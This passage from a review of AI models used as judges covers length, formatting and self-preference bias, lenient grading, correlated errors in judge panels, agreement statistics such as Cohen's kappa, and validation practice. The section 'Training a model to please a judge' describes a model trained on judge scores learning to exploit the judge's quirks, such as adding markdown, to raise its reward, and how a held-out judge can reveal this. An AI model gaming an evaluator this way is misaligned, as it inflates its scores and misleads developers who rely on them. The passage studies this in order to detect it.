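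Recent studies disagree about whether length bias has faded, partly because they define it differently. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. A study that counted every preference for a longer answer as bias would wrongly include those verdicts. Soumik's results also changed when a calculation error was corrected. The original analysis had counted which position won instead of which answer was longer. One list of findings in the paper still has all five judges preferring shorter answers, but the corrected figures show that three preferred longer ones.

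The task and the rubric also differ between studies. Many rubrics reward completeness, which favors longer answers, so some of the preference for length comes from the judge following its instructions. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical experiment in which another team paired long answers with unrelated questions. The answers still received high scores, which no rubric would justify.

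The simplest remedy for style bias is to strip the formatting before judging, although this also removes tables and lists that help the reader. Asking the judge to reason first reduced the formatting preference from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made their outputs longer. None of the prompting methods Soumik tested reduced length bias in every judge.

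Combining reasoning, a rubric and swapped order raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 71.0%, the best result of any setup in the study. This cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. But the same combination lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%, so each remedy needs to be tested on the task the judge will perform.

### Recognition or familiarity

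A judge that prefers its own answers may do so because it recognises them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this on news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Shown one of its own summaries and one by a person or another model, GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own writing raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, although the researchers acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

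Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that AI judges appear to prefer their own answers because they favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. The researchers measured familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, as it usually can with its own writing. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and about equally for their own answers and other models'. The researchers could not check this explanation on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in their study, because they had no access to its perplexities.

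More recent evidence fits familiarity better than recognition. When Ansari and colleagues told judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, though it should have risen if recognition were the cause. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from their own model family, and that accounting for this difference shrank the family preference by 61%. Familiarity therefore probably explains much, but not all, of the effect.

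### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Comparing its verdicts with human ones only partly settles which. In Wataoka and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. However, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so the other 12% may have included many close calls, on which any judge would make more mistakes.

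*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier studies had overstated self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. A model often can't judge a question that it answered wrongly, so it may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't tell which answer is right. The paper therefore compared how strongly a judge favoured its own wrong answer with how strongly it favoured another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted only the difference as self-preference.

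On the knowledge exam MMLU, Llama 3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65% chance of being better than a correct one. It gave other models' wrong answers about 42%, so its self-preference was 23 points. Making the same comparison in repeats of four earlier studies removed 89.6% of the measured effect. In the repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, no self-preference remained, and GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones.

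Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of equally good answers instead. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues calculated

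self-preference = share of pairs in which the model picks its own answer in both orders − share of pairs of other models' answers in which it picks a designated one in both orders

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, 31 points above a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, 23 points below a baseline of 42.2%.

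A score near zero doesn't mean that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2-3B was almost exactly neutral, but it chose the same answer in both orders for less than 2% of pairs, so its choice nearly always depended on the order. Yang and colleagues therefore also gave each judge 100 pairs with a large difference in quality. Thirteen of the 20 models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, only three were roughly neutral, six clearly favoured their own answers and four clearly favoured those of other models. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a reasoning model, got only 51% of these easy pairs right, possibly because the prompt required a single-letter reply.

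The weak point of this method is its definition of equal quality. When GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average. That is more than twice the gap the method allows between "equal" answers, so many of these pairs may differ in quality. The baseline also corrects for judges that choose answers by position, but not for judges that prefer a certain style, so a judge that prefers detailed answers and also writes them will seem to favour itself.

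The newest judges all favoured their own answers in Ansari and colleagues' study. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients, then ranked all eight answers with the names of the models hidden. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. Even judges whose answers ranked among the weakest did this. In simulated conversations with patients, the difference was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

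This method compares verdicts on the same answer, so how well a model writes doesn't affect the result. But the result still includes disagreements about the subject itself. A model that treats a certain drug as the right treatment will recommend it and then, as a judge, approve the recommendation. That may not be favouritism as Roytburg and colleagues define it, but it distorts a ranking just as much.

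*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports the opposite result for ten judges rating choices that models had made. The raw scores suggested self-preference, but no significant effect remained after the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices. Individual judges varied a lot, so evaluators can't assume a standard size for the bias and subtract it. The safest remedy is to keep models from judging comparisons that include their own answers, though this may rule out the strongest available judge.

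If that isn't possible, changing the prompt can help. Yang and colleagues had four judges that favoured their own answers choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of each judge's five choices. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but most of that came from a 69.9% drop in one judge, LongCat. The longer prompts and outputs also cost more.

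### Related models

Judges also favour models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families compare answers from those same families, but no judge saw its own answers. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
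| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge shows that Qwen and Yi both favour their own family by 7.6 points. The average over the four families is 6.7 points, more than most of the gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten. A simpler calculation would compare each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure Qwen looks strongly biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

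An AI judge may favour a model that was trained on text written by the judge or a related model. This can happen because developers often train a model on text written by a stronger one, and that stronger model or a relative of it may also be the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) names this problem and reports experiments in which judges favoured models trained on related data. It covers three cases, in which the judge is the model that wrote the training data, is related to it by descent, or belongs to the same family. If a start-up trains its chatbot on answers written by GPT and then uses a GPT judge to compare it with a rival, the chatbot may win partly because it has learned to write like the judge. An unrelated judge would avoid this, but outsiders often can't find out which model wrote a developer's training data.

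### Leniency

A judge that approves nearly everything can look accurate if most of the work is good. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of programming feedback. The models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and each model then judged whether every comment was valid. Human experts checked the comments from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, at 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid ones, more than any other judge.

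The consequences follow from a short formula. If a share g of the outputs is correct, and the judge accepts correct outputs at rate TPR (the true positive rate) and rejects wrong ones at rate TNR (the true negative rate), the pass rate it reports is

pass rate = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

When half the outputs are wrong, a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% reports a pass rate of 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 85.5%.

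| Outputs that are really correct | Pass rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 85.5% |
| 80% | 91.8% |
| 92.5% | 94.4% |
| 100% | 96.0% |

This leniency inflates scores and hides differences between systems. The judge's scores for a system that is right 80% of the time and one that is right half the time differ by only 6 points, although the real gap is 30. The error is also easy to miss when most comments are valid. About 92.5% of the comments in the study were, and on such a set this judge would be 90.7% accurate, slightly worse than a program that approved everything. AICET's project page, *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, describes such judges as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

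Jain and colleagues call the pattern agreeableness, but their data doesn't show what causes it. A judge that misses a fault will usually approve the output, so poor checking and a tendency to agree produce the same result. To catch a bad comment on a student's program, the judge has to work out what the student meant the program to do, what it does instead, and whether the suggested fix would work.

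An evaluator who knows a judge's two rates can solve the formula for g, the true share. But with these rates, each percentage point of noise in the reported pass rate becomes almost five in the corrected one. Jain and colleagues reduced this noise by using all 14 judges together. They estimated each judge's rates from human labels on comments written by five of the models, then used those rates to predict the quality of the other models' comments. The largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge.

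The method assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every model it assesses. In the six sets of comments that the experts labelled, between 86.5% and 95.4% of the comments were valid, so the study can't show whether the correction would work for a much worse model.

### Panels of judges

A panel of judges that decides by majority vote can be more accurate than its individual members. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such judges, this rises to 90%. According to Kohli, a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets.

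AI judges, however, tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, about 2.6.

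The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, while a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two similar tests and on a set of answer pairs, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items.

An evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel was still 4.5 points more accurate, on average, than a judge picked at random. Kohli used classification and preference tasks, and errors may be less correlated when judges grade long answers.

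Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little, because errors were almost as correlated between model families as within them. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely improved the result.

A mixed panel can still partly offset opposing biases, such as one judge's preference for Qwen and another's for Gemma. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced by model family. But a panel can't cancel a bias that most of its members share, such as a preference for markdown.

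Leniency is such a shared bias, and letting a minority of judges reject a comment corrects it better than a majority vote does. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the 14 judges had a maximum error of 14.8 points, which fell to 4.8 after the researchers repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected cut the maximum error to 2.8 points. That rule still caught only 31% of the invalid comments, and the researchers needed human labels to choose the threshold of four. It also takes 14 verdicts per comment instead of one.

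### Training a model to please a judge

People can deliberately write text that sways an AI judge regardless of the text's quality. A model can also learn to do this, without anyone intending it, when developers use the judge's scores as training rewards.

Even without training, picking the answer a judge scores highest favours answers the judge overrates. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and that both vary by the same amount. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, about half of its score advantage over the average answer will come from better quality and the rest from error. Training repeats this selection many times. Once real improvements become hard to find, exploiting the judge's errors may be the easiest way to raise the score.

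The biases measured above suggest that a model trained on these judges' verdicts would quickly learn to use markdown and only slowly learn to answer correctly. Under the lenient judge from the Singapore study, correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of passing from 75% to 96%, whereas a perfect judge would raise it from 0% to 100%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, adding markdown to an answer without changing its content would raise its expected win rate against the plain version from 50% to 88%.

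Once every answer has the favoured format, it no longer gives any of them an advantage, but the scores stay inflated relative to those from before training. The judge's earlier agreement with human graders also becomes less relevant, because it was measured on answers that nobody had optimised for that judge.

Developers can keep a second judge out of training and check whether its scores rise along with those of the judge used in training. If only the training judge's scores rise, the model has probably learned that judge's quirks. If both rise, the improvement may be real, but the model may also have learned a mistake the two judges share. To tell these last two cases apart, developers need people to grade fresh samples throughout training, which brings back some of the cost the judge was supposed to save.

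## What agreement with human raters shows about a judge

Evaluators usually check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. In the best-known example, the 2023 MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 85% of pairwise comparisons, while two human raters agreed with each other on 81%. By this measure, GPT-4 seems to grade at least as well as a human.

### What the 85% leaves out

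Both figures exclude comparisons that either side called a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a human 66% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. On follow-up questions, the rates were 66% for GPT-4 and 67% for the humans.

Leaving out ties removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between a GPT-4 verdict and a human vote. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the human both called a tie in only about a third of those 484 cases. The study also counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie when it changed with the order of the answers, so the 85% figure excludes those cases too.

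This flatters weak judges most, as a second set of about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena shows.

| Judge | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties | Share of votes left after removing ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 54% | 51% |
| Claude v1 | 84% | 53% | 48% |

Claude v1, which had the strongest position bias of the three, is 3 points behind GPT-4 without ties but 11 points behind with them.

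Comparing GPT-4's 85% with the humans' 81% is also less fair than it looks, because a judge that sides with the majority will seem to agree with people more than they agree with one another. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees (33%), but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people (67%). Zheng and colleagues therefore also measured how often a human rater agreed with the majority of raters, which is the most that any judge could achieve. This ceiling was 90% without ties and 81% with them, so GPT-4 was 5 points below it on the first measure and 15 on the second. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because each rater's own vote counted towards the majority.

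The margin of error on GPT-4's 4-point lead over the humans is about 4 points even if all the votes were independent, so the lead could easily be chance. The agreement rate also depends on which models the judge compares, and it rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. The study's six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so it included many easy comparisons.

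### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who flipped coins would agree on half of all two-way comparisons. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, measures how far agreement rises above what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

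Without ties, GPT-4's kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. With ties there are three possible verdicts, so chance agreement is about a third if raters use all three equally often. Kappa is then (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.49. The same calculations for two humans give 0.62 and about 0.45. Researchers often call a kappa near 0.5 "moderate", and on this task people agree with each other at about that level.

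Kappa is especially useful for exposing a lenient judge. On the comments about students' programs, of which 92.5% were valid, a typical lenient judge would be 90.7% accurate and approve 94.4% of all comments. Chance agreement would then be 0.925 × 0.944 + 0.075 × 0.056, or about 88%, so the judge's kappa would be only 0.24. A judge that approved every comment would have a kappa of 0. For this reason, Google recommended chance-corrected measures in guidance from October 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*).

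Kappa also depends on the mix of items, which makes it hard to compare across tests. A judge that is right on 96% of valid items and 96% of invalid ones has a kappa of 0.92 if half the items are valid, but 0.76 if 92.5% are.

### An audit of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest test of judges so far in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three benchmarks. They used 2,391 comparisons with human votes from MT-Bench, 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer from RewardBench. They had to shuffle RewardBench's answers because the usual software always puts the preferred one first. Without shuffling, the correct label would never vary, so chance agreement would equal observed agreement and every judge's kappa would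 be 0.

The table shows kappa on each benchmark for six of the judges. The last column gives the share of JudgeBench verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 25.3% |
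| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 19.6% |

All 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, but between 0.27 and 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Many rank changes mean little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, while the margin of error on one judge's kappa is about 0.03. But Llama's drop on JudgeBench is far too large to be noise. It can predict which answer people prefer about as well as the best models can, but it often can't tell which answer is correct.

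MT-Bench probably separates judges poorly because its labels are human votes, and people often disagree. The judges' scores cluster around the 0.45 to 0.50 that two humans reached in 2023, and a judge more careful than the voters would gain little. JudgeBench has no such limit, and scores there have risen quickly, from 67% correct for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 96% for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so some judges might do better in normal use.

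Norman and colleagues' main finding is "kappa deflation", the gap between a judge's raw agreement and its kappa, which they attribute to chance agreement. In their example, a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48. On MT-Bench, the gap was 34 to 41 points for every judge.

Chance correction alone can't produce that gap. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about a third, and at that level 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, only 7 points lower. For kappa to fall to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%. With two labels, that would require both raters to use the same label for more than four-fifths of the items, but the paper describes the labels as balanced.

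Ties are a more likely explanation. The paper's raw agreement excludes items that people called a tie, while its kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is a third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023 with ties included. In that case, about 20 of the 37 points of "deflation" come from comparing two different sets of items, and the other 17 come from correcting for chance. The paper doesn't state this breakdown, which is inferred from the arithmetic.

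The gap was smaller on RewardBench, at about 10 points on average, because most judges got more than 90% of the pairs right. On a two-way test with balanced labels, kappa is 2pₒ − 1, so the gap is 1 − pₒ, the judge's error rate. This is a simpler explanation than that of Norman and colleagues, who attribute the smaller gap to the type of labels.

### Consistency from run to run

Seventeen of the judges also evaluated the same items three to five times. Norman and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two sets of ratings, to measure how well the runs matched. An alpha of 1 means identical verdicts every time, and the average was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench.

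Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but also the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Its share of verdicts for answer A was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of a fair judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as consistent, at 0.988, and its share was 12.5 points away. A judge that always chose answer A would also be perfectly consistent, so high consistency can occur with strong bias, though the researchers call this combination a paradox.

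High consistency is therefore weak evidence that a judge is right, but low consistency does indicate a problem. According to Lagonsin, Google's guidance is to treat large swings between runs as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. The audit probably shows the judges at their most stable, because it ran them at temperature 0, where a model picks its most probable next word. In earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite, judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

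### When more than one verdict is reasonable

A judge and a person can disagree without either being wrong. When human raters in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. The raters called its verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some raters may have been swayed by a fluent explanation, but many comparisons probably had no single right answer.

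Evaluators usually validate a judge by collecting human ratings, combining them into one gold label per item, and counting how often the judge matches it. This method doesn't allow for items with more than one correct rating. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call a rating task indeterminate when many of its items can have several correct ratings. For example, raters may reasonably disagree about how helpful a long answer is, and whether a remark is toxic can depend on the culture. Guerdan and colleagues find that the way evaluators ask for ratings can distort the validation of a judge.

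Suppose two judges have to flag toxic comments. Of 100 comments, 60 have one correct rating, and either rating is defensible for the other 40. Most raters, forced to choose, mark those 40 as toxic, and their choice becomes the gold label. The first judge gets all 60 clear cases right and marks the 40 borderline ones as harmless. The second makes 12 mistakes on the clear cases but marks the borderline ones as toxic. The first judge matches the gold labels 60% of the time and the second 88%, although only the second made any real mistakes. If raters could mark every rating they considered acceptable, the first judge would score 100% and the second would still score 88%.

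### Changes of substance that judges miss

Most tests of judges change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that gave every answer the same score would pass all of these tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether verdicts change when they should.

Their seven judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The researchers used one model to make small edits to such claims. Surface edits changed only the wording or layout, while substantive edits made the claim broader or more certain. For instance, a substantive edit could take a statement that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin and extend it to all basins, or remove the word "may". Three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim go further, and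 the researchers kept 246 substantive edits and 96 surface edits.

Each judge gave a score, and Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off at which the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the surface edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the surface edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the substantive ones.

| Edit | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
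| Extending the claim to another field | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general rule | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | 21.0% |
| Reordering clauses (surface) | 8.4% |
| Changing the tone (surface) | 5.3% |
| Changing the format (surface) | 2.9% |

The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1% of the substantive edits, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9.3%. A looser cut-off would catch more substantive edits, but more surface edits would also change the verdict. Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, and the study covers only one kind of quality, so stronger judges or other tasks might give better results. But the weakness could matter at a bank, where telling a customer that a card "should arrive by Friday" is a different promise from saying that it "will arrive by Friday".

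High agreement with people can hide such a weakness if the human labels are easy to predict from style. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to guess which of two answers people had preferred, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The programs matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench and 62.4% of the labels on RewardBench. RewardBench's designers tried to control for length, but the preferred answer is now the shorter one in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge can raise its score by favouring short answers.

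If 67.4% replaces 50% as the baseline in the kappa formula, GPT-4's 85% agreement with human raters on MT-Bench gives a kappa of 0.54 instead of 0.70. That may be too low, because well-organised answers are often better, and the two studies used different selections of votes. But it suggests that a judge could reach much of this agreement without understanding the answers.

Norman and colleagues found almost no link between answer length and the judges' verdicts on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is odd if the human votes partly follow length, because judges that agree with those votes about 80% to 85% of the time should follow it too. The voters may have responded to other surface features, or the measure may miss some of the effect.

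### Reliability statistics that describe the test items

Some statistics promise to measure a judge's reliability without any human labels. One is KR-20, which psychologists use for exams made up of right-or-wrong questions. For a judge that checks answers against a list of K criteria, it is

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / σ²)

where pₖ is the share of answers that meet criterion k and σ² is the variance of the total scores. The statistic is high when some answers meet most of the criteria and others meet few. It is low when all the answers are of similar quality, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

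*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, can mislead when it is read as a judge's reliability. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions by including or leaving out ten specific points in each, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked every answer for every point, and 180 of its outputs were usable. It was wrong on 4.72% of the points. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free labels, so a perfect judge would have received almost the same score.

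The near-exact match is partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised the statistic. Zhu's simulations give stronger evidence. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A judge with a 20% error rate could score slightly higher than one with a 10% error rate (0.457 against 0.451) if the answers it judged varied more.

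The same problem affects the dependability index, a statistic for pass-or-fail decisions. The judge's decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the pass mark, but the index was only 0.52 to 0.74. Even for the error-free labels, it was only 0.54 to 0.68. Zhu also criticises a paper that treats reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, because reliability depends partly on which answers the model graded.

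A simple check is to calculate the statistic for the correct labels as well as for the judge's verdicts. But an evaluator with correct labels can also measure the judge's error rate directly.

### What a sound validation reports

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) sets out 45 questions for documenting an AI judge and recommends piloting the judge on a random sample of cases plus some deliberately hard ones. A bank could run such a pilot before using a judge to check its assistant's replies. It would need to report the two groups separately, because the random sample estimates how often the judge is right in normal use, while the hard cases show how it fails.

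Several people then have to label the same replies, marking every acceptable verdict if the rubric allows more than one. The report should give the judge's agreement with these raters, both with and without ties, its kappa, and the same figures for pairs of human raters. A kappa of 0.5 for the judge is good if the bank's experts reach 0.5 with each other, but poor if they reach 0.9.

Neither agreement nor kappa shows which kind of mistake the judge makes, so the bank also needs separate rates for bad replies accepted and good replies rejected. Zhu recommends reporting these rates for each criterion. In the science test, the judge marked 10.4% of the missing points as present and 0.1% of the present points as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might remove many of the mistakes. Because errors cluster like this, Zhu calculates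 margins of error by resampling whole questions instead of single verdicts.

To check a judge's stability, Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs, both answer orders, and two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. Their protocol accepts a position bias of up to 10 points, meaning a 60–40 split between two equally good answers. That is too lenient for comparing similar models unless the evaluator balances the answer order. Repeated runs of one prompt show only random variation, so Zhu suggests rewording the instructions to see whether the verdicts depend on the wording.

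Chen and colleagues suggest two more checks. The first is to report how well a program can predict the human labels from style alone. The second is to test the judge with both surface and substantive edits. To test substantive edits, the bank could change one date or fee in each of 50 good replies and see whether the judge's verdicts change. People still have to confirm that each edit works as intended, and in the study they rejected 42 of the 288 substantive edits and 94 of the 190 surface edits.

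Google's guidance also recommends running at least two different judge models on the same output. Lagonsin reports that this is meant to help teams notice, without immediate human review, when evaluation quality is declining. But Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, advises giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, and Kohli's nine judges counted for only about two independent votes. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and it is more useful to look at where they disagree to find replies a person should check.

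The bank would also need to repeat at least part of the validation whenever the model, the prompt or the type of request changes. Chehbouni and colleagues criticise the common assumption that a judge validated in one study will work in another setting, and companies may update a model without notice.

All of this depends on having enough human labels, especially for bad replies. If 10% of the assistant's replies are faulty, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 faulty ones. If the judge catches 10 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The bank could improve the estimate by labelling extra replies from conversations that led to complaints, provided it weights the results to match the normal mix of conversations.

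## Judging models that are better than the judge

A newly released model may be better than every model available to judge it. A weaker judge will reject some right answers because it can't tell that they are right, and approve some wrong ones because it would have made the same mistake. A few gold labels (trusted verdicts, usually from human experts) can help correct the distorted scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, adding the judge's verdicts can at best halve the number of gold labels needed.

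### How judge bias can reverse a ranking

Dorner and colleagues treat every answer as either right or wrong. A model's true score, b, is the share of its answers that are really right, and the judge's score is the share that the judge approves. The judge approves a right answer with probability p and rejects a wrong one with probability q. Judge bias is the judge's score minus the true score:

JB = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

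The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but approved, which raises the score. The second is the share that are right but rejected, which lowers it. Even if p and q stay the same, the bias depends on b, so the lenient judge of programming feedback would inflate a weak model's score far more than a strong one's.

Bias can differ enough between models to reverse their ranking, though a bias that was equal for all of them would leave it intact. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and an evaluator uses its answers as the key. Models A and B each get those 80 questions right, plus some of the other 20.

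| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and so is the judge | 80 | 80 |
| Right, but the judge is wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong, and so is the judge | 15 | 5 |
| True score | 85 | 95 |
| Score by the judge's answers | 95 | 85 |

When a question has only two possible answers, a model that gets it wrong along with the judge must have given the same answer, so it is marked correct. Model B is marked wrong whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. These errors raise A's score by 10 points and lower B's by 10, so A scores 10 points higher than B even though B is 10 points more accurate.

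The ranking reverses completely only if there are two possible answers and the models are right wherever the judge is. The second condition is somewhat realistic, because earlier research cited by Dorner and colleagues found that better classifiers are mostly right where worse ones are. They illustrated the effect on MMLU, using GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, as the answer key. They ranked Claude Sonnet and several fictional versions of it, which they made by correcting some of its wrong answers. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, judged the ten models with the best MMLU scores. The models' order changed a lot but did not reverse.

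### What a high agreement rate can hide

A judge that agrees with the truth on a share r of the answers can bias a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. For example, if a model's true score is 70% and the judge's agreement is 85%, the measured score would be 85% if all the judge's mistakes were approvals of wrong answers, and 55% if they were all rejections of right answers.

A judge can overrate one model and underrate the other, so a judge that agrees with the true labels at rate r on each model is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that is 30 points. To guarantee the correct ranking of two models that are 2 points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

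This is the worst case. A judge with much lower agreement can still rank models correctly if its mistakes are random. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the right MMLU answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random, and it still ranked the models almost perfectly. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between models, but with enough questions the order stays the same. Kohli's panel of nine judges showed that AI judges' mistakes are not random in this way, and an agreement rate can't show whether a judge's mistakes will distort the ranking.

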